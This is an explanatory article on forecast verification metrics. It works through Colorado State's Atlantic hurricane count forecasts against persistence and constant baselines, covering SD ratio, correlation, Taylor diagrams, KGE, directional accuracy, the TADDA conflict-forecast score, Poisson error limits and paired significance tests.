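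Some hydrologists want forecasts to vary as much as the observations do, and a single score can't settle how much accuracy they should give up for that. Hodson, Over and Foks (2021) argue in *Mean squared error, deconstructed* for splitting the mean squared error into interpretable parts, which they did for three streamflow models at 1,021 American gauges. Readers can then see whether a forecaster lost accuracy through bias, the wrong amount of variability or poor correlation.

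### Inflating forecasts and adding noise

According to *Reply to "Comment on 'Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling'"* (Maraun, 2014), William Klein and colleagues noticed in 1959 that statistical temperature forecasts predicted extremes less often than they occurred. The remedy was inflation, which multiplies each forecast's distance from the average by the factor that makes the SD ratio 1. Glahn and Allen pointed out in 1966 that this increases the RMSE.

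Inflation later spread to climate research, where scientists use the large-scale patterns in a climate model to estimate local weather. Von Storch (1999), in *On the Use of "Inflation" in Statistical Downscaling*, objected that inflation treats all local variation as if large-scale patterns had caused it. But two days with nearly the same large-scale pattern can have very different rainfall. He also proved that inflation raises the MSE. His proof assumes that the predictor and the outcome have the same variance, and his result matches the formula above with *a* set to 1.

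von Storch recommended adding random noise to the estimates instead. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report, from the United Nations' climate panel, describes inflation and noise as the two methods that researchers had used to restore the missing variability.

Adding noise reduces accuracy even more than inflation does. In the hurricane example, a forecaster could add realistic noise by drawing a random count from a Poisson distribution with the correct mean of 4 or 10. The errors would then include chance variation from both the draw and the season itself, and the MSE would double from 7 to 14.

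| Forecast | SD ratio | Correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 0 | undefined | 4.00 |
| 4 or 10, the expected count | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.65 |
| 3 or 11, inflated | 1 | 0.75 | 2.83 |
| Random count with the correct mean | 1 | 0.56 | 3.74 |
| Count from a random past season | 1 | 0 | 5.66 |

The argument for noise is that a simulation has a different purpose from a forecast, a distinction Maraun makes. A forecast should be as close as possible to what will happen, while a simulation should produce a series that behaves like real observations, for use in another calculation.

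Suppose a relief agency has supplies for 12 hurricanes a season and must buy more for each hurricane beyond that. If it budgets using forecasts of 4 and 10, it will expect never to need extra supplies. Widening the forecasts to 3 and 11 doesn't change this. In reality, it will need extra supplies for an average of 2.7 hurricanes a decade. Random counts with the correct mean would give the right average, though they would be poor forecasts for any particular year.

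Inflation is therefore of little use for either purpose. Maraun tested it on forecasts of extremes, which it was supposed to improve. He simulated 100,000 outcomes, used three methods to forecast which would be in the highest 5%, and scored each method against the long-run odds, so that a score of 0 means no improvement. With a correlation of 0.7, the ordinary forecasts scored −0.01 and the inflated ones −0.28. The inflated forecasts caught more of the extremes but predicted too many that did not occur. The third method, which forecast the probability of an extreme outcome, scored 0.20.

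Inflation also exaggerates trends. In the hurricane example it multiplies every departure from the average by 4/3, so a correctly predicted long-term increase of three hurricanes a year would become an increase of four. Gerd Bürger, whom Maraun was answering, defended inflation partly by arguing that local trends can differ from large-scale ones. Maraun agrees that they can, but replies that the inflation factor depends only on how much variance the predictor leaves unexplained and has no physical connection with the local trend. This seems decisive, since a weaker predictor would produce a larger factor and therefore a larger trend.

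Many weather centres produce ensembles, which are sets of model runs for the same period that start from slightly different conditions. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, explain that each run should have the same long-run variance as the real weather, so a single run should have an SD ratio of 1. They recommend checking this directly, because standard tests of an ensemble's spread can give a perfect result even when the variance of the runs is wrong.

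The average of the runs should vary less, because averaging removes much of the chance variation. In the hurricane example, one random count with the correct mean has a ratio of 1, the average of ten such counts 0.78, and the average of a very large number 0.75. Anyone who calculates a ratio from an ensemble should say whether it is for single runs or their average.

### Smoothing in machine-learned weather models

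Developers of weather models have seen the same effect. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model to forecast global weather by minimizing squared error on past data. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, measured how much variability GraphCast lost.

They compared forecasts with the actual weather separately for patterns of different sizes. For each size they calculated an amplitude ratio, which corresponds to the SD ratio, and a coherence, which corresponds to the correlation. When they trained a coarser version of GraphCast, the amplitude ratio and coherence closely followed each other for temperature patterns about 400 km across, as the formula predicts. The model first learned to smooth these patterns, then restored some of their strength as it got better at predicting them.

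Small patterns are harder to predict, so they lose the most variability. In GraphCast's five-day forecasts, patterns about 1,250 km across had lost a quarter of their natural variance, which corresponds to an SD ratio of 0.87, and smaller ones had lost more. The model could still predict where a hurricane would go, since large-scale winds steer it, but it made the storm too weak. Its five-day forecast for Hurricane Ian in 2022 placed the storm within about 125 km of the correct position but made it unrealistically weak.

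The "double penalty" in the title is the reason for this smoothing. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is wrong both where the storm was and where it was forecast, while a forecast with no storm is wrong only where the storm was. In the hurricane record, the busy season of 2020 gave persistence large errors in both 2020 and 2021. Of those two years, the constant forecast of 7 missed only 2020 and was exactly right in 2021.

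Subich and colleagues removed the incentive to smooth by changing the error measure. For a single unbiased series, the MSE is

$$\text{MSE} = \text{SD}(y)^2\left[(1-a)^2 + 2a(1-r)\right]$$

The penalty for poor correlation contains *a*, so a model can reduce it by making its forecasts vary less. The new measure replaces that *a* with 1, or with *a*² if the forecasts vary more than the outcomes. A model then can't reduce the penalty further by making its forecasts vary less than the outcomes, and the best ratio is 1 whatever the correlation.

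They retrained GraphCast with this measure for the equivalent of about 26 days on one graphics processor. In longer forecasts, the retrained model's variability was roughly realistic for patterns of about 160 km or larger and slightly too high for smaller ones. Its storms were as strong as those in the weather data it started from, and its errors in storm position were about the same as before.

This is a good trade for people who need realistic storms, but the retrained model isn't more accurate in every sense. Restoring the full variability must increase the squared error for any pattern that the model predicts no better than before, so a comparison based only on RMSE would favour the smoother model.

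### A good ratio from last year's counts

On the hurricane record, persistence has an SD ratio of 0.85, closer to 1 than the 0.75 of Colorado State's August forecasts. But its RMSE is 4.36, more than twice their 1.98. Ranking the two by how close their SD ratios are to 1 would therefore put the much less accurate forecast first.

Persistence did well on the ratio because its forecasts are almost the same set of numbers as the outcomes. The forecasts for 2016 to 2026 are the counts for 2015 to 2025, so ten of the eleven also appear among the outcomes. The only difference is that the forecasts include the four hurricanes of 2015 and the outcomes include the one hurricane of 2026. If four had formed in 2026, the ratio would have been exactly 1. In a long record with a stable climate, persistence will have a ratio close to 1 whether or not last year's count is related to this year's.

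The persistence forecasts had almost no correlation with the outcomes (−0.08), so the best ratio would have been 0. The gap between the ratio and the correlation contributes 8.8 to the persistence forecasts' MSE of 19.0, but only 0.02 to the MSE of the August forecasts. Both sets of forecasts average 7.9 hurricanes, so they have the same small bias.

A forecaster could get an even better ratio without looking at any data after 2015. Alternating between 4 and 10 hurricanes, starting with 4 in 2016, gives an SD ratio of 0.93 and an RMSE of 4.84. The forecast for 2020 is then 4, which is ten too low. Starting with 10 instead lowers the RMSE to 3.98 but leaves the SD ratio at 0.93.

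## Testing whether the forecasts moved in the right years

Correlation pairs each forecast with the outcome for the same year, so it can show whether the forecasts rose and fell in the right years. Over 2016 to 2026, it is 0.79 for Colorado State's August forecasts and −0.08 for persistence. The two had similar SD ratios (0.75 and 0.85), but only Colorado State's forecasts tended to be high in busy years and low in quiet ones. Correlation is undefined for the constant forecast of 7 because the formula divides by the forecasts' standard deviation, which is zero.

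Two seasons, 2020 and 2026, account for most of the correlation of 0.79. In 2020 the forecast was 4.1 hurricanes above the average forecast and the outcome was 6.4 above the average outcome, which gives a product of 26.0. In 2026 both were far below average, and the product is 25.9. The products for all eleven years add up to 66.6, so these two years contribute 78% of the total.

The 2026 forecast was three hurricanes too high, which ties it for Colorado State's largest miss. Adding that season to the previous ten worsens the RMSE from 1.84 to 1.98 but raises the correlation from 0.70 to 0.79. The correlation rises because the forecast was low in a very quiet year, even though it was not low enough to be accurate.

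Correlation also ignores bias and scale. If Colorado State had added five hurricanes to every forecast, the correlation would still be 0.79, but the RMSE would be 5.62. Doubling every forecast wouldn't change the correlation either, but the forecast for 2020 would be 24 hurricanes and the RMSE would be 8.71. *Forecast verification* lists association, the quality that correlation measures, separately from bias and accuracy.

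### What "45% of the variance" means

Klotzbach and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 for all of Colorado State's August hurricane forecasts from 1984 to 2025. They write that the forecasts "can explain ~45% of the variance" in hurricane counts, which is the square of 0.67.

"Explain" here means only that the straight line that best predicts the outcomes from the 42 forecasts has squared errors 45% smaller than those from always predicting the average outcome. The line's RMSE, which is measured in hurricanes, is only 26% smaller, because the square root of 0.55 is 0.74. The 45% doesn't mean that 45% of the forecasts were right, or that the forecasters understand 45% of the causes of hurricanes.

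Nobody could have issued the line's predictions in advance, because fitting the line takes all 42 outcomes. The published forecasts match the line only if they have no bias and the best SD ratio, and otherwise they do worse. For 2016 to 2026 the difference is tiny, with a squared correlation of 63% and a skill against the average outcome of 62%. For persistence the squared correlation is 0.6% but the skill is −86%, so persistence does much worse than forecasting the average outcome every year. Squaring also removes the sign, so forecasts with a correlation of −0.67, which would tend to be high in the quiet years, would also "explain" 45% of the variance.

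A long record can have a respectable correlation just because the forecasts are higher in busy eras than in quiet ones. Klotzbach and colleagues date the current active era in the Atlantic to 1995, so their 42 years include a quiet period and a busy one. Suppose that quiet-era seasons average five hurricanes and busy-era seasons eight, with Poisson scatter, and that a record contains equal numbers of each. Someone who forecast 5 for every quiet-era season and 8 for every busy-era season would have a correlation of about 0.51 over a long record, even though the forecasts never changed within an era. Some of Colorado State's correlation of 0.67 may come from this difference between eras, and some comes from hurricanes that had already formed by August.

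Klotzbach and colleagues also report higher correlations for 2014 to 2025 than for 1984 to 2013 at every issue date, with the largest gains for the earliest forecasts. They credit better physical understanding, newer models and better data, but caution that twelve years is a short sample. The seasons themselves may also have contributed, because correlation tends to be higher when the outcomes vary more. Without 2020 and 2026, the correlation in the hurricane record is only 0.50, though the forecasters and their methods are the same.

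### The Taylor diagram

Correlation doesn't measure scale and the SD ratio doesn't measure timing, so it makes sense to look at both. *Summarizing Multiple Aspects of Model Performance in a Single Diagram*, by the climate scientist Karl Taylor (2000; published as a journal article in 2001), shows them in one diagram, along with the RMSE that remains after removing bias. The method starts from the fact that the variance of the errors, divided by that of the outcomes, is 1 + *a*² − 2*ar*, where *a* is the SD ratio and *r* the correlation. The law of cosines has the same form. If two sides of a triangle have lengths 1 and *a* and meet at an angle *φ*, the square of the third side is 1 + *a*² − 2*a* cos *φ*. The two formulas match when cos *φ* = *r*.

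The diagram shows the outcomes as a point on the horizontal axis, at a distance of 1 to the right of the origin. Each set of forecasts is a point at a distance *a* from the origin, and the line from the origin to that point makes an angle with the horizontal axis whose cosine is *r*. Forecasts with a correlation of 1 are on the axis to the right of the origin, those with a correlation of 0 are directly above the origin, and those with negative correlations are to the left. The distance between a forecast's point and the outcomes' point is the bias-free RMSE, in units of the outcomes' standard deviation.

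| | SD ratio (distance from origin) | Correlation | Angle | Distance from outcomes | Bias-free RMSE (hurricanes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast | 0.75 | 0.79 | 38° | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| August forecast, stretched | 1.00 | 0.79 | 38° | 0.65 | 2.06 |
| Constant 7 | 0 | undefined | none | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| Persistence | 0.85 | −0.08 | 94° | 1.36 | 4.35 |

The constant forecast is at the origin, where the angle doesn't matter. Persistence is almost directly above the origin and slightly to the left, so it would be missing from the many Taylor diagrams that show only positive correlations. It is farther from the outcomes than the origin is, which means it did worse than a constant forecast.

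The diagram also shows why the best SD ratio equals the correlation. Stretching or shrinking a set of forecasts moves its point along a straight line through the origin. That line is closest to the outcomes' point where it meets a perpendicular from that point, at a distance *r* from the origin. For Colorado State, *r* is 0.79. The August forecasts have an SD ratio just below this, and stretching them to a ratio of 1 moves them past the closest position.

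Bias doesn't affect the position of a point, so a forecaster whose forecasts are always five hurricanes too high could look excellent. Taylor suggests attaching a flag to each point, as long as the bias and at right angles to the line joining it to the point for the outcomes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance from the end of the flag to the point for the outcomes is the full RMSE. In the hurricane record the flags would be short, at 0.09 for the August forecasts and persistence, and 0.20 for the constant.

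Taylor's first example compares 28 climate models' simulations of rainfall over India through the year. The curves are too tangled to read when plotted together, but the diagram makes the models' different faults visible. Three of the models have similar correlations, but one has a seasonal cycle that is far too weak and another has one that is far too strong. A fourth has a cycle of roughly the right strength, but its monsoon arrives too early. With only three sets of hurricane forecasts to compare, the table is enough, and Taylor agrees that an unfamiliar diagram is hardly worth drawing for a single comparison.

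It is tempting to turn the two coordinates into one score. Taylor offers two formulas as illustrations, the simpler of which is

$$S = \frac{4(1+r)}{(a+1/a)^2\,(1+r_0)}$$

where *r*<sub>0</sub> is the highest correlation that anyone could achieve. The other raises 1 + *r* and 1 + *r*<sub>0</sub> to the fourth power, which punishes poor correlation more. With *r*<sub>0</sub> set to 1, the August forecasts score 0.82 on the first formula and 0.59 on the second. Persistence scores 0.45 and 0.04. Nothing about the forecasts has changed between the two, so a reader who sees only the 0.45 might think that last year's count is a moderately good guide to this year's. Taylor says plainly that the balance between variability and correlation is partly a subjective choice.

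### The Kling-Gupta efficiency, step by step

Hydrologists often make that choice by using the KGE, which also accounts for bias. Gupta and colleagues treat the ratio of the means, the SD ratio and the correlation as coordinates, and define the KGE as 1 minus the distance from the ideal point, where all three equal 1.

For the August forecasts:

1. The forecasts average 7.91 hurricanes and the outcomes 7.64, a ratio of 1.036. Its squared distance from 1 is 0.001.
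2. The SD ratio is 0.748, with a squared distance of 0.064.
3. The correlation is 0.792, with a squared distance of 0.043.
4. The three add up to 0.108, the square root is 0.33, and the KGE is 0.67.

The next table adds the baselines, the stretched forecasts and the forecaster who alternates blindly between 10 and 4. The correlation is undefined for the constant forecast, so the table lists it as 0, as *Inherent benchmark or not?* (Knoben, Freer and Woods, 2019) does.

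| | Ratio of means | SD ratio | Correlation | KGE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.98 |
| August forecast, stretched | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2.08 |
| Alternating 10 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 3.98 |
| Persistence | 1.04 | 0.85 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 4.36 |
| Constant 7 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | −0.42 | 3.26 |

Stretching the forecasts to an SD ratio of 1 removes the KGE's variability term and leaves its correlation and bias terms unchanged, so the score rises to nearly the value of the correlation. The RMSE gets worse because squared error is lowest when the SD ratio equals the correlation. The correlation is 0.79, which is closer to the original SD ratio of 0.75 than to 1.

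### Criticisms of the KGE

Many people read the KGE as they would a skill score, with zero as the level of a forecast that always equals the average outcome. Knoben and colleagues list several studies that treat negative values as failures, and show that this is a mistake. Such a forecast has a ratio of means of 1, an SD ratio of 0 and a correlation that they set to 0, so its KGE is

$$1 - \sqrt{0^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} = 1 - \sqrt{2} \approx -0.41$$

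They conclude that a model with a KGE above −0.41 improves on the average. That is true only if improvement is measured by the KGE itself. In the hurricane record, persistence has a KGE well above −0.41, although its RMSE is a third higher than the constant's. Any forecasts with the right mean and the right spread but no correlation with the outcomes have a KGE of 0. Picking past seasons at random would produce such forecasts, on average, in a long record. So a KGE between −0.41 and 0 may show only that the forecasts varied.

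Knoben and colleagues warn against interpreting KGE values like those of the older Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, hydrologists' name for squared-error skill against the average outcome. They added a fixed amount to each day's measured flow in several rivers, which creates bias but leaves the correlation and the SD ratio perfect. In a steady river, a bias of 39% gave a KGE of 0.61 and a skill of −0.95. In a very variable one, a bias of 97% gave a KGE of 0.03 and a skill of 0.96. The scores differ because the KGE compares the bias with the average flow, while squared-error skill compares it with the standard deviation of the flow.

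The KGE therefore penalizes small biases heavily when events are rare. If events average 0.5 a year and the forecasts average 1, the ratio of the means is 2 and the KGE can't be above 0, even if the forecasts rise and fall in the right years. The same excess of 0.5 in a count that averages 50 would barely lower the KGE.

The equal weighting of the KGE's three parts has no deep justification. Gupta and colleagues wanted to expose a problem with squared error, and wrote that an improved measure of performance was not their main purpose. They also gave a version with adjustable weights. Hodson and colleagues object that composite scores of this kind are inherently subjective and that only their parts can be interpreted. Tyralis and Papacharalampous add that the KGE is not an average of yearly scores, as the MSE is, so the usual theory of consistent measures doesn't apply to it. The KGE therefore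 doesn't make clear which single number a forecaster should report for next year.

Researchers still debate whether to use either efficiency to judge accuracy. Williams (2025) advises against it because both scores mix up a model's accuracy with the variability of the river. *Comment on Williams (2025)*, by Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), calls these concerns valid. For hurricane forecasts, it seems safest to report the ratio of means, the SD ratio and the correlation, and to treat the KGE as optional.

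### Directional accuracy

Some users only want to know whether there will be more hurricanes than last year or fewer. Directional accuracy is the share of years in which the forecast got this right. A forecast is right if the change it predicted from the previous year's count has the same sign as the actual change.

Four hurricanes formed in 2015. Colorado State forecast six for 2016 and seven formed, so it correctly predicted an increase. It got the direction of change right in 10 of 11 years, or 91%. The exception was 2023, when it forecast a rise from eight to nine but the count fell to seven.

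This score is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast of 7.2 every year, the unrounded long-run average, also gets 10 out of 11. It implies a fall after a year with 14 hurricanes and a rise after a year with four, and both are very likely whatever the weather does. It is wrong only in 2026, when the count fell below the previous year's five. If years are unrelated and ties are rare, always forecasting the median gives the right direction 75% of the time. To see why, suppose last year's outcome was higher than a share *u* of all possible outcomes. The chance that this year's is higher still is then 1 − *u*. The median forecast always picks the likelier direction, so its chance of being right is the larger of *u* and 1 − *u*, which averages three quarters. A directional accuracy of 70% may therefore be worse than that of a forecast with no skill, even though it is well above a coin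 toss.

Some forecasts implied no change, although the count in the hurricane record changed every year. A checker can mark these ties as wrong, leave them out or give them half credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No change forecast | Ties wrong | Ties left out | Ties half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast | 10 | 1 | 0 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Constant 7.2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
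| Constant 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 64% | 88% | 77% |
| Persistence | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0% | undefined | 50% |

Rounding 7.2 to 7 lowers the constant forecast's score by up to 27 percentage points, because seven hurricanes formed in three of the preceding years, and the rounded forecast then predicts no change. Persistence always forecasts no change, so its score depends entirely on the rule for ties. Observed counts can also stay the same from one year to the next, and often do when events are rare. Two independent Poisson counts are equal about 11% of the time if their mean is 7, but 47% of the time if it is 0.5. For rare counts, it is better to treat "no change" as a third category, alongside increase and decrease, and to report how often each was forecast and how often it occurred.

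The definition of a forecast change also needs stating, because some people would compare this year's forecast with last year's forecast instead of last year's count. Under that definition, Colorado State gets the direction right seven times and wrong twice in the ten years from 2017, with one tie because it forecast eight hurricanes in both 2021 and 2022.

Directional accuracy does not measure the size of an error. The 2018 forecast counts as a success even though it was three hurricanes too low, while the 2023 forecast, which was two too high, counts as the only failure.

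### TADDA and the conflict forecasts

Researchers who forecast deaths in armed conflict tried to reward direction and size together. The Violence Early Warning System (ViEWS), a public forecasting project, ran a competition to predict changes in the monthly number of people killed in state-based violence in Africa, by country and for smaller areas. The quantity to forecast was

$$Y = \ln(X_{\text{new}} + 1) - \ln(X_{\text{old}} + 1)$$

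where *X*<sub>new</sub> is the number of deaths in the target month and *X*<sub>old</sub> the number in the last month known. A rise from 9 deaths to 19 gives ln 20 − ln 10 = 0.69, and adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Positive values mean escalation and negative values de-escalation. As Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, explain, these have very different implications, so the organisers wanted a measure that would penalise a forecast for pointing the wrong way.

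The organisers had announced the MSE in advance, and they added a new measure called targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation (TADDA). TADDA adds a penalty to the absolute error only when the forecast and the outcome lie on opposite sides of a tolerance band around zero. The penalty is the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band. In the main version the band ran from −0.048 to +0.048, roughly a 5% change. If the forecast is +0.50 and the outcome is −0.30, the absolute error is 0.80, the penalty is 0.50 − 0.048 = 0.452, and the TADDA is 1.252.

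No entry beat a model that forecast no change everywhere, which is the same as a persistence forecast. The independent scoring committee decided to rely mainly on the MSE because TADDA would have favored models that predicted almost no change.

For example, suppose a forecaster believes that deaths have a 60% chance of doubling and a 40% chance of halving. If we ignore the added 1, *Y* will be either +0.69 or −0.69.

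| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| +0.69 (doubling, the median) | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| +0.14 (the mean) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0 (no change) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| +0.048 (edge of the band) | 0.68 | 0.68 |

If only absolute error counts, the forecaster should predict that deaths will double. Under TADDA, the best forecast is a rise of about 5%, even though the forecaster is certain that won't happen. A forecast of no change comes second, ahead of the mean of the forecaster's actual beliefs. In this example, predicting a large change is the better choice only when the forecaster is more than two-thirds sure of the direction. TADDA therefore gives forecasters a reason to avoid predicting change, although it was designed to reward them for predicting its direction.

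Bracher and colleagues prove the general rule. A forecaster who gives each direction less than a 50% chance should report the median, which then lies inside the band. One who is slightly more confident in a direction should report the edge of the band. The forecast should go beyond the edge only when the forecaster is more confident still, and even then it should usually be closer to the band than the median is.

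They also tested this on the competition's task for 2017 to 2019. They built a simple probability forecast from each country's last nine months of deaths. They then used its means, which suit the MSE, as one set of point forecasts, and the numbers that minimise expected TADDA as another. The table gives the averages over forecasts made two to seven months ahead, and includes the ViEWS project's combination of models for comparison.

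| | MSE | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| ViEWS combination | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Simple forecast, means | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple forecast, fitted to TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The ViEWS combination has the best MSE of the four and the worst TADDA score. The simple forecast scores better than a forecast of no change on TADDA only when it is fitted to TADDA, and 79% of the forecasts in that version are exactly zero.

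The penalty isn't the only reason a forecast of no change can score well. The true change was zero in 72% of cases, and absolute error already favours a forecast of zero when zero is the median, as it does for rare hurricane landfalls. A forecast of no change scores badly where the counts keep changing. On the hurricane record, with the same logarithms and tolerance, TADDA is 0.26 for the August forecasts, 0.33 for the constant 7 and 0.46 for persistence, which forecasts no change.

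TADDA also had more than one version. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022), an entry in the competition, used one that adds a penalty equal to the full size of the forecast when the signs differ and the error exceeds a tolerance. One of its two tolerances was the standard deviation of the actual changes, which varies with the data and the forecast horizon. On average, the entry's method beat a simpler one on the MSE and on TADDA with either tolerance, so the choice of measure didn't always matter.

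Bracher and colleagues suggest separating the two tasks. Forecasters could report a mean, judged by squared error, and a probability that deaths will rise, judged by the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 otherwise). A more general solution is to ask for a probability distribution, as the next competition did. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) asked entrants for random draws from their predicted distribution of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Such draws can show that a large escalation is possible even when the most likely outcome is no deaths. A single year would provide little data for evaluation, so the organisers also requested forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October.

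## Telling a real difference from chance in a short record

Eleven August forecasts are a small sample, so some of Colorado State's lead over the two baselines may be luck. One way to check is to calculate how large the errors would be for someone who knew the odds exactly. Another is to compare the forecasts with a baseline year by year and see how much the result depends on a few seasons.

### The smallest error anyone could expect

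If a count follows a Poisson distribution and the forecaster knows its mean *λ*, the lowest possible RMSE over the long run is √*λ*. For the lowest MAE, the forecaster reports the median, *m*, and the expected error is

$$\text{MAE} = \lambda - m + 2\,[\,m\,F(m) - \lambda\,F(m-1)\,]$$

where *F*(*k*) is the chance of *k* events or fewer. When *λ* is a whole number, the median equals the mean and the formula shortens to 2*λP*(*λ*). For large means it is close to 0.8√*λ*.

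| Mean count | Lowest RMSE | Lowest MAE | Lowest MAE as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 74% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 39% |
| 7.64 | 2.76 | 2.21 | 29% |
| 100 | 10.00 | 7.97 | 8% |

As counts get larger, the unavoidable error grows in units but shrinks as a percentage. An error of 20% would be excellent for a product that sells once a day but poor for one that sells a hundred times a day.

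People who compare groups of forecasts often overlook this. To demonstrate the mistake, Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, built an artificial forecast for the Walmart sales in the M5 competition. They worked backwards from the sales, choosing expected values that made the sales look like Poisson draws. The forecast was therefore equally good in every department, but the usual measures suggested otherwise:

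| Department | Average daily sales per product and store | MAE | MAE / average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.90 | 37% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 77% |

A manager would waste time trying to improve the food forecasts because of their MAE or the hobby forecasts because of their percentage errors.

Tichy and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts of similar size and comparing each group's error with the Poisson limit for that size. They tried this on more than 250 million next-day forecasts for the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's. Fresh food had an MAE of 1.72 and non-food products 0.50, but the product categories performed almost equally well among forecasts of similar size.

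The Poisson limit is only approximate for shop sales. At Sainsbury's, customers bought about one item in eight together with another of the same product, which adds scatter to the sales counts. The limit would be a bad guide for bathroom tiles, which sell in large batches or not at all.

### Errors below the Poisson limit

Colorado State's August hurricane forecasts seem to have been more accurate than those of someone who knew the odds exactly. The outcomes average 7.64, so if the counts are Poisson, the RMSE should be at least 2.76 and the MAE at least 2.21. The forecasts have an RMSE of 1.98 and an MAE of 1.73.

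Because a Poisson variance equals its mean, the limit is higher in busy years. Dividing each squared error by that year's forecast puts the years on the same scale. If every forecast were the true mean, each result would average 1 and the eleven would add up to about 11:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{11}\frac{(f_i-y_i)^2}{f_i} = \frac{1}{6}+\frac{4}{8}+\frac{9}{5}+\dots+\frac{9}{4} \approx 7.0$$

A total of 7.0 or less would occur in about one record in five, and an MSE as low as 3.9 in one in ten. The low MSE is rarer because the MSE gives more weight to 2020 and 2024, when the forecasts were highest and the errors were small for such busy years. Luck is a plausible explanation, but real forecasters don't know the true mean, and their mistakes about it should push the total above 11.

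Hurricanes that had already formed by August explain little of the gap. In *Forecast of Atlantic Seasonal Hurricane Activity and Landfall Strike Probability for 2024*, Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues (2024) list two hurricanes by 5 August, so ten of the 12 they forecast had yet to form. The 2025 and 2026 forecasts included no hurricanes that had already formed.

On average, 6.5 of a season's 7.2 hurricanes form after July. Removing the other 0.7 from each year's uncertainty would lower the expected sum of squared errors from 87 to about 79, still well above the actual sum of 43. Even if two hurricanes had formed before every August forecast from 2016 to 2024, a generous assumption, the scaled total would rise only from 7.0 to 8.7.

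The remaining possibility is that hurricane counts have less random scatter than a Poisson distribution. This would happen if one hurricane made another less likely for a while, for example by stirring up cooler water. The older forecasts provide some evidence for this, since the August RMSE of 1.9 that Owens and Landsea found for 1984 to 2001 is also below the Poisson limit of 2.4 for their long-run average of 5.7 hurricanes.

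With a mean of 5.7, the scaled squared errors for those 18 seasons add up to about 11. Including the recent record brings the total to about 18, compared with an expected 29. Chance alone would produce a total that low about 7% of the time. This result is suggestive, but it leaves out the seasons from 2002 to 2015, including 2013, when the forecasters missed badly.

Tichy and colleagues list other reasons why forecasts can seem to beat the Poisson limit. Overfitting is one, but it can't have affected forecasts that were published in advance. Bias is another, because forecasts that are too high also raise the limit used to judge them. The hurricane forecasts add up to 87 and the outcomes to 84, so the effect is small. Tichy and colleagues also doubt results from groups of fewer than about 100 forecasts, and the hurricane record has only eleven.

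### Comparing each year with the constant

Over the eleven years, Colorado State's MAE was 0.55 lower than that of a constant forecast of 7. The yearly differences show where this lead came from:

| Year | August forecast's absolute error | Constant's absolute error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2017 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 2 | 7 | −5 |
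| 2021 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2022 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2024 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 2025 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 2026 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Sum | 19 | 25 | −6 |

Colorado State's forecast was closer in five years, the constant was closer in five, and they tied in 2019. Colorado State's lead comes from the three most unusual seasons, 2020, 2024 and 2026, when its total error was 11 hurricanes smaller than the constant's. In the other eight years the constant did better, with a total error of 8 against 13. People who need seasonal forecasts probably care most about unusual seasons, so this is a point in Colorado State's favour, but the lead depends on only three observations.

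A paired comparison tests whether the average difference could be due to chance. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.30 (dividing by *n* − 1, as this test requires). Dividing that by √11 gives a standard error of 0.69, which is roughly how much the average difference would vary between records of this length. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{-0.55}{0.69} = -0.79$$

With eleven years, *t* must be beyond ±2.23 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the two forecasts were equally accurate in the long run, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 45% of the time (the *p*-value). The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.1 to +1.0, so the data fit both a large advantage for Colorado State and a moderate one for the constant.

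Pairing the errors by season matters because both forecasts cover the same seasons. Owens and Landsea instead used an F test, which compares two mean squared errors as if they came from unrelated samples. For the August hurricane forecasts, the ratio of the mean squared errors was 1.82 in Colorado State's favour, which was not significant. But the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was significant, with an *r*² of 0.44.

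The recent record has the same combination of results. Its correlation of 0.79 has a *p*-value of about 0.004, so the forecasts probably contained information about which years would be busy, although the *p*-value rises to about 0.17 without 2020 and 2026. The correlation doesn't prove that the forecasts were more accurate than the constant forecast, because forecasts that change from year to year can add errors in ordinary years.

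A difference that isn't significant may still be real. If Colorado State's true advantage were 0.55 hurricanes a year and the differences kept varying this much, the test would need about 70 years of forecasts for a 50% chance of detecting it, and about 140 years for an 80% chance.

The choice of error measure affects how likely the test is to detect a real difference. Fissler and colleagues explain that detection is more likely when the variance of the score differences is small compared with the square of their average. That ratio is 17.7 for absolute errors in the hurricane record but only 5.8 for squared errors. The squared errors give *t* = −1.38 and a *p*-value of 0.20, which is stronger evidence than the absolute errors give but still weak. One season, 2020, accounts for 61% of the difference in total squared error.

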